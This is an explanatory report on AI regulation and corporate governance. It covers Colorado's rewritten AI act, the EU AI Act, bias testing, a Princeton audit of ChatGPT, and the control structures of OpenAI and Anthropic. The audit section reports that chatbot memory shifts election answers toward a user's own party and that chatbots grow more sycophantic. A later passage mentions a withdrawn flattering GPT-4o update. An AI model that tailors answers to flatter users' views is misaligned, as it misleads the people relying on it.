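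Colorado's AI law also helps people who sue under the state's older anti-discrimination laws, because both developers and deployers can be liable, in proportion to their fault. Under federal law, Mobley spent more than a year establishing that he could bring such a claim against a developer, Workday. In Colorado, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended. A contract can't shift the cost of one company's discrimination to the other. As in Connecticut, using AI is no defence.

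Of the cases in this reference, however, the act's notice and review duties clearly cover only hiring software. The act excludes advertising, so it would not cover Facebook's delivery of job adverts. Chatbots are generally exempt if their makers neither intend nor allow them to be used for important decisions. Hospitals and health insurers are mostly exempt except as employers, though they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. A separate Colorado law, listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026), sets requirements for AI that health insurers use to review treatment.

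### Individual rights and group patterns

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the new act shifts attention from the technology to its outcomes. This is true for individual outcomes, but the act no longer requires anyone to compare outcomes between groups, which is how researchers found most of the biases described so far.

In the hospital example, Brenda's low medical bills kept her out of the care programme. If the new act had covered her, she could have learned that software helped make the decision and asked for her data. All of the data would have been correct, and she would have had no right to correct the score itself. A careful reviewer might have noticed how ill she was and enrolled her, but Black patients who didn't ask for a review would still have been left out.

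Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If 50 of them ask for a review and the reviewers reverse 40 decisions, the other 960 people remain rejected. If an impact assessment identified the fault, the employer could fix it for everyone.

No company in Colorado had to complete an impact assessment, so it is unknown whether the assessments would have worked. Deployers would have assessed their own systems, and the attorney general, but not the public, could have requested the results. New York City's experience suggests that many companies ignore such duties when they expect no inspection. The better argument for keeping the assessments is that investigators would have had a record to demand when something went wrong.

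### The argument moves to the rules

Lobbying resumed over the attorney general's detailed rules. Before a hearing on 26 October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, demanded at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear and a published estimate of the cost (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer organisations argued that the draft still let deployers avoid responsibility.

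The act applies only if software has "materially influenced" a decision, and the most important dispute is over when that has happened. Under the draft rules, the attorney general can presume influence if the decision-maker saw the software's output about a person and the decision matched it. The company can rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that a reviewer independently examined substantial information.

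Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, which is a fair statistical point. If a recruiter and a program each independently reject 80 per cent of applicants, they will still agree on 68 per cent of applicants (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Without the presumption, however, the state would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and the employer is in a much better position to show how it made the decision. The presumption would also make it harder for employers to escape the act by calling the software one factor among several, as they can in New York City.

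California's new rules, which start on the same day, are easier to avoid because they apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer can avoid them if someone who understands the software's output reviews it with the other evidence and makes the final decision. When the rules do apply, they generally require the employer to offer an opt-out or a human appeal.

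xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act was still pending in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The lawsuit could still delay the new act, but the duty to prevent unintended disparities, which was the main target of the federal complaint, no longer exists.

### The European Union's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery. Others are used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, pricing of life and health insurance, policing and border control. The hiring entry includes targeted job advertisements, so it may cover some of the ad delivery systems that Colorado leaves out. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk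 category if it performs only a minor task and does not profile people.

Article 10 requires a developer's training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. This requirement mainly addresses sampling bias. The hospital's cost records would probably have met it, since they were accurate and described the patients the hospital treated.

A less famous part of the same article comes closer to addressing label bias by requiring developers to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The maker of the health-risk score would have had to write down that it was using spending to represent illness, which might have prompted somebody to check that assumption. Developers must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them.

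The act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. Awareness alone may not help much, since some British police officers relied too heavily on face recognition results despite instructions not to.

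Some deployers must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe who will be affected, how those people might be harmed, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and life or health insurance systems. Most private employers don't have to complete an assessment, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

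Under the EU law, developers certify their own compliance for most of the listed uses. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. How much companies fear these fines will depend on whether national authorities inspect the paperwork.

### Why bias testing needs sensitive data

A developer can't check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing, or guessing, who belongs to that minority. But European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. These rules are meant to protect minorities from misuse of their data, but they can also make discrimination against them harder to detect.

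Guessing is a poor substitute. The bank in the first section approved 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another of the same size, an impact ratio of 0.625. Suppose the groups are ethnic ones, and an auditor who estimates ethnicity from surnames puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured approval rates are

first group: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56 per cent

second group: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 per cent.

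The ratio rises to about 0.76, although the bank has not changed any decisions. Random mistakes about who belongs to which group make a biased system look fairer than it is.

The AI Act's solution was a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other companies, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

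These conditions are reasonable, because a database of people's ethnicity is dangerous if it leaks or a future government seizes it. But the exception does not cover deployers, such as employers and banks that only use a system, although bias often depends on how and where they use it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the act to extend the exception to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. That would make testing for bias easier, but it would also give many more companies a reason to collect sensitive data.

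### Europe's delay

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Commission's main justification was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

The lack of technical standards is a better reason for delay than a general complaint about cost. "Sufficiently representative" could mean many things, and a company that guessed wrong might have to rebuild its product. However, the European Union could have started with duties that need no technical standard, such as describing who might be harmed.

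The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to comply only if its developer later makes significant changes to its design. A company can therefore sell a hiring tool until December 2027 without meeting the new standards, and employers could keep using it for years. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

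The European Union has postponed its core duties but not repealed them. Colorado also postponed its duties before repealing them, so the EU's may not take effect on the new dates.

### When correcting bias counts as bias

Colorado's 2024 act and the Trump administration both opposed biased AI but meant nearly opposite things by it. Under the act, a large unexplained gap between groups could be evidence of discrimination. The administration objected that companies would distort accurate results to close such gaps. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results".

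The administration had already put its view into federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order cited an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. It named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into their models' answers. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give a model or the tests they have run on it.

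The order has a good point about historical pictures. A user who asks for a medieval pope and gets a picture of a woman has received a wrong answer, even if the training was well-meant. Questions about the present are harder. When Google's image results for "CEO" showed a higher share of women than the real share among chief executives, some people could see that as correcting a bias, while the order's supporters could see it as introducing one.

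An accuracy test can settle the first kind of dispute but not the second. The order treats one answer to the second as neutral, which is a political choice, as was the exemption for diversity in Colorado's act. Governments are entitled to choose what they buy, and the order does not regulate what companies sell to anyone else. But a developer may prefer to change its model for everyone rather than maintain a separate one for federal agencies.

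### Measuring political slant

Researchers at Princeton found a way to measure one kind of slant without agreeing on a neutral answer. *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), from the Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users just before the November midterm elections. The users lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

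A browser extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times through the participant's account, twice with memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, voting advice and local election news. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory had been on.

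ChatGPT's wording varies each time, so the researchers used the difference between two answers without memory as a baseline for chance variation. Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than this baseline, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

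Comparing answers to the same question makes the result less dependent on the judges' own politics. If a judge rates everything half a point too favourable to Democrats, subtracting one score from the other removes the error. The comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's answers lean left or right overall, because that would require an agreed neutral point.

The effect is small, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. Nobody has shown that it changed a vote. But an ordinary audit could miss it, because if memory moves answers slightly left for Democrats and equally far right for Republicans, the average slant across all users doesn't change. A model could therefore look neutral to a federal buyer while its answers shift slightly toward what users on each side already believe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that information about a user makes chatbots more sycophantic.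 The effect doesn't require any political intention by OpenAI.

### Regulatory capture or a better law?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry influences its own regulation so much that the rules serve the industry at the public's expense. Rodriguez came close to alleging this in May 2026, when he told a Senate committee that his 2024 act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" spent to influence AI policy, according to News From The States. Axios (2026) described the rewrite as a major win for business and quoted Polis celebrating a lower "cost of doing business in Colorado".

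Heavy lobbying and a result that industry likes are not enough to prove capture. Companies would also lobby against a law that really was badly written, and they would be pleased if lawmakers fixed it. More useful evidence would be:

- Fit: whether the changes address the specific faults that critics identified, or go much further.
- Authorship: whether companies wrote the text themselves, which drafts and emails can reveal.
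- Concessions: whether the industry also had to accept terms it disliked.
- Results: whether the new law prevents or uncovers harm at a lower cost than the old one would have.

Colorado's rewrite looks suspicious because it goes further than the complaints about vagueness and cost required. Lawmakers could have addressed vagueness by naming acceptable tests for discrimination, and cost by requiring impact assessments only from large companies. Instead, they removed the duty of care and the assessments for all companies, including those that could easily afford them.

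The concessions suggest the opposite. Developers probably did not want to lose the right to make customers pay for their discrimination claims, and the definition of human review is demanding. The near-unanimous vote is harder to interpret. It might reflect a good compromise, but lawmakers who wanted stronger protection may have considered this the best they could get, since the old act was due to take effect within weeks and was being challenged in court.

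Evidence of who drafted a law would help most in judging whether industry captured it. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), a report for NPR, describes technology companies trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. That is much stronger evidence of attempted capture than a count of lobbyists, though it concerns chatbot laws and not Colorado's rewrite. When the heads of AI companies propose rules for their own industry, it is also useful to check whether those rules would exempt their products.

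The evidence so far suggests that industry pressure and the federal lawsuit weakened Colorado's act far more than was needed to fix its faults, but calling the result regulatory capture would overlook what companies had to accept. The first evidence on results should come in January 2028, when the attorney general must start reporting each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies received time to fix a violation. Those figures will not include biased systems that nobody looked for.

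## Company structures meant to restrain profit: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic say they have limited their own pursuit of profit by writing a public purpose into their charters and giving people other than investors the power to protect it. On paper, some of those people can put that purpose ahead of revenue, but there is little public evidence that they ever have.

### What directors owe, and who can hold them to it

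Company directors have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act carefully and loyally in the interests of the company and its shareholders. In ordinary business, courts rarely second-guess an informed decision, so a board can usually delay a product for safety tests and defend the delay as good for the company in the long run.

The duty is most restrictive when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing would have breached their duty, even if they had considered him the wrong owner.

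A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement allows directors to give up some profit but doesn't specify when they should. The public purpose is also so broad that a board could cite it to justify either releasing a powerful medical model early or holding it back.

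Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so a user who got bad advice from a chatbot cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Going public therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic's directors. At the offer price of $83, a shareholder needs about 24,000 shares, whereas 2 per cent of the company would have cost roughly $30 billion. Winning is still difficult, because courts defer to directors who were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act absurdly.

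There is little precedent, because the other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

### OpenAI's non-profit and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were unlikely to provide, so it set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would get the rest. A cap that high would restrain profit only if OpenAI became enormously successful, but the non-profit's board also controlled the company and had a duty to the mission, not to investors.

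On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

Fortune says the board reportedly acted partly over safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an independent review that instead blamed a breakdown in trust. The episode is therefore poor evidence of a board putting safety before revenue, but it suggests that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff will leave with him. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion.

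### The powers the non-profit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company and left the non-profit mainly to fund charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have gone to court to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI dropped the proposal to end the non-profit's control.

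Under the version completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake and can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance interests.

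Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens the foundation's control over the company. If the foundation dismissed the company's directors, it would largely be dismissing its own. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's meetings without a vote.

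### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of shares that make this possible.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
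| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors and settles almost everything else that shareholders decide. Four of the seven founders can control it. If no majority of founders agrees, the votes of their Class F share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. This would not weaken their control, because the Class F share carries the same votes however little stock they own.

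The trust elects the other four directors. It has seats for five trustees, who Anthropic says hold no equity and do not share in profits. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security specialist, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a physicist. Trustees choose their own successors. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing states that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence products mainly through the directors they pick.

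The trust's majority of four board seats out of seven is not fully secure. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats and let employees decide. The trust can therefore count on only three seats, the same number as the founders.

The trust has also left a board seat empty. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, but a resignation in May reduced them to three of six. The seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed in late October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke tied votes, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). So for at least five months, the directors chosen to protect the mission could not outvote the others.

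### How the arrangements can end

The founders lose their share after 90 days with fewer than three of them in their joint company. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trust's lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left.

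A safeguard against bad trustees is reasonable, since nobody elects them. But founders and employees own stock, so the people best placed to override the trust are among those who gain most from a higher share price.

Outsiders could not examine these terms until October 2026. Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. The terms are now public but hard for investors to enforce. According to Rohan Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held a tenth of the relevant voting shares for a year. At the offer price, that stake could be worth up to about $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement.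 No public official has a role like the one the attorneys general have at OpenAI.

### What the share sale changes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to net about $117 billion, including proceeds from a private sale to seven technology companies. Its new shareholders cannot vote the managers out, so pressure for revenue will have to reach the managers in other ways.

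The most important commercial pressure is probably the bill for computing power. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months from October 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue, so Anthropic can afford them only if it grows very quickly.

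Some suppliers are also investors. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Zinner says $10 billion of Google's financing remained available after the sale. A delayed product could therefore cost Anthropic funding as well as sales. Zinner adds that having such contract rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

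Employees will feel the pressure too, because they can now see the value of their shares every day. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees have when they act together.

On the other hand, the money makes a short delay easier to survive. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. If a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of one quarter's revenue, it would lose about $3.4 billion. Mowshowitz says the company had $131 billion on hand before the sale, so the loss would be under 3 per cent of that. With these commitments, though, Anthropic probably can't afford years of slow growth.

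### Decisions that cost money

There seems to be no public record of OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust stopping a release or changing a product. At both companies, management makes the first decision. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate.

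Managers have sometimes given up revenue themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Defense Department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust made either decision. Both companies are public benefit corporations, but they made opposite choices about adverts, so the legal form evidently did not determine the choice.

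The lack of recorded vetoes doesn't show whether the structures work. Managers may avoid proposing things they expect the directors to reject, and boards meet in private, so objections may go unreported. But there would also be no recorded vetoes if the overseers never objected to anything. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the companies to publish what the safety committee or the trust asked them to change, and whether they made the changes.

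Anthropic has loosened a commitment in its safety policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the 2023 version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind. The current policy lets Anthropic go ahead partly on the grounds that rivals' systems would pose similar risks anyway. If it relies heavily on that argument, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, which gives the trust a veto. But the policy still gives the company a permitted reason to continue under competitive pressure.

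Even a board willing to lose money may not prevail if the owner can sell the part of the business in dispute, as happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, despite the lost revenue. Seven American states withdrew pension investments worth almost $1 billion from Unilever, according to Fortune. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local firm that kept selling there.

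The clearest effect of OpenAI's structure was that two attorneys general, who had no shares to protect, could demand conditions before the company restructured. They had this legal authority because a charity controlled the business.

### Staff who speak up or leave

Boards and regulators often depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and threatened to take away their vested equity if they refused. It dropped the practice after the press reported it.

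California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities, and requires the developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly covers staff who work on critical safety risks, and it is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An engineer who discovered that a chatbot's recommendations secretly favoured advertisers would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected illegality but not those who report harmful conduct that is legal.

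Some employees have resigned and criticized the companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

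Resignations like these are a useful warning, because people who leave give up good jobs. But they don't establish that a particular product is unsafe or show whether colleagues with the same information disagreed. The companies also lose the people most likely to object. Even so, in October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. His advice makes sense if objecting from inside has no effect, but not if it sometimes delays a dangerous release. The companies publish too little for anyone to know which is true.

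### The consumer-protection probe

The Federal Trade Commission can demand information without relying on insiders to volunteer it. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

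The agency is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. If a company falsely claims that it tests its models thoroughly or keeps adverts from influencing answers, the agency can act without proving that any director neglected the public purpose. It could therefore enforce some of the companies' voluntary promises. However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. As of early December, the agency had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

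### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing for the leading developers, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

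The best argument for these rules is that a company that delays a release on its own loses customers to rivals that don't. A law can prevent that by making everyone wait. It would also continue to apply if a founder left, a trustee lost interest or a supplier demanded more revenue. Outside testers' pay would not depend on the product's success, at least if the developer did not choose them.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. His best argument is that fixed costs would weigh more on smaller companies. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, while a rival with revenue of $1 billion would spend 5 per cent. Anthropic could also help define the tests, since few others have comparable expertise, and might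 favour methods it already uses. Officials with the power to block training could also use it against companies they dislike, which is easy to imagine given Anthropic's own dispute with the Defense Department.

Parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. The plan covers the leading developers, including Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most, because its rivals could use the time to catch up. Lawmakers could deal with the fixed costs by exempting small developers and having a public body choose the testers. Whether the law protected Anthropic from competition would depend largely on which developers they exempted and who advised them on that decision.
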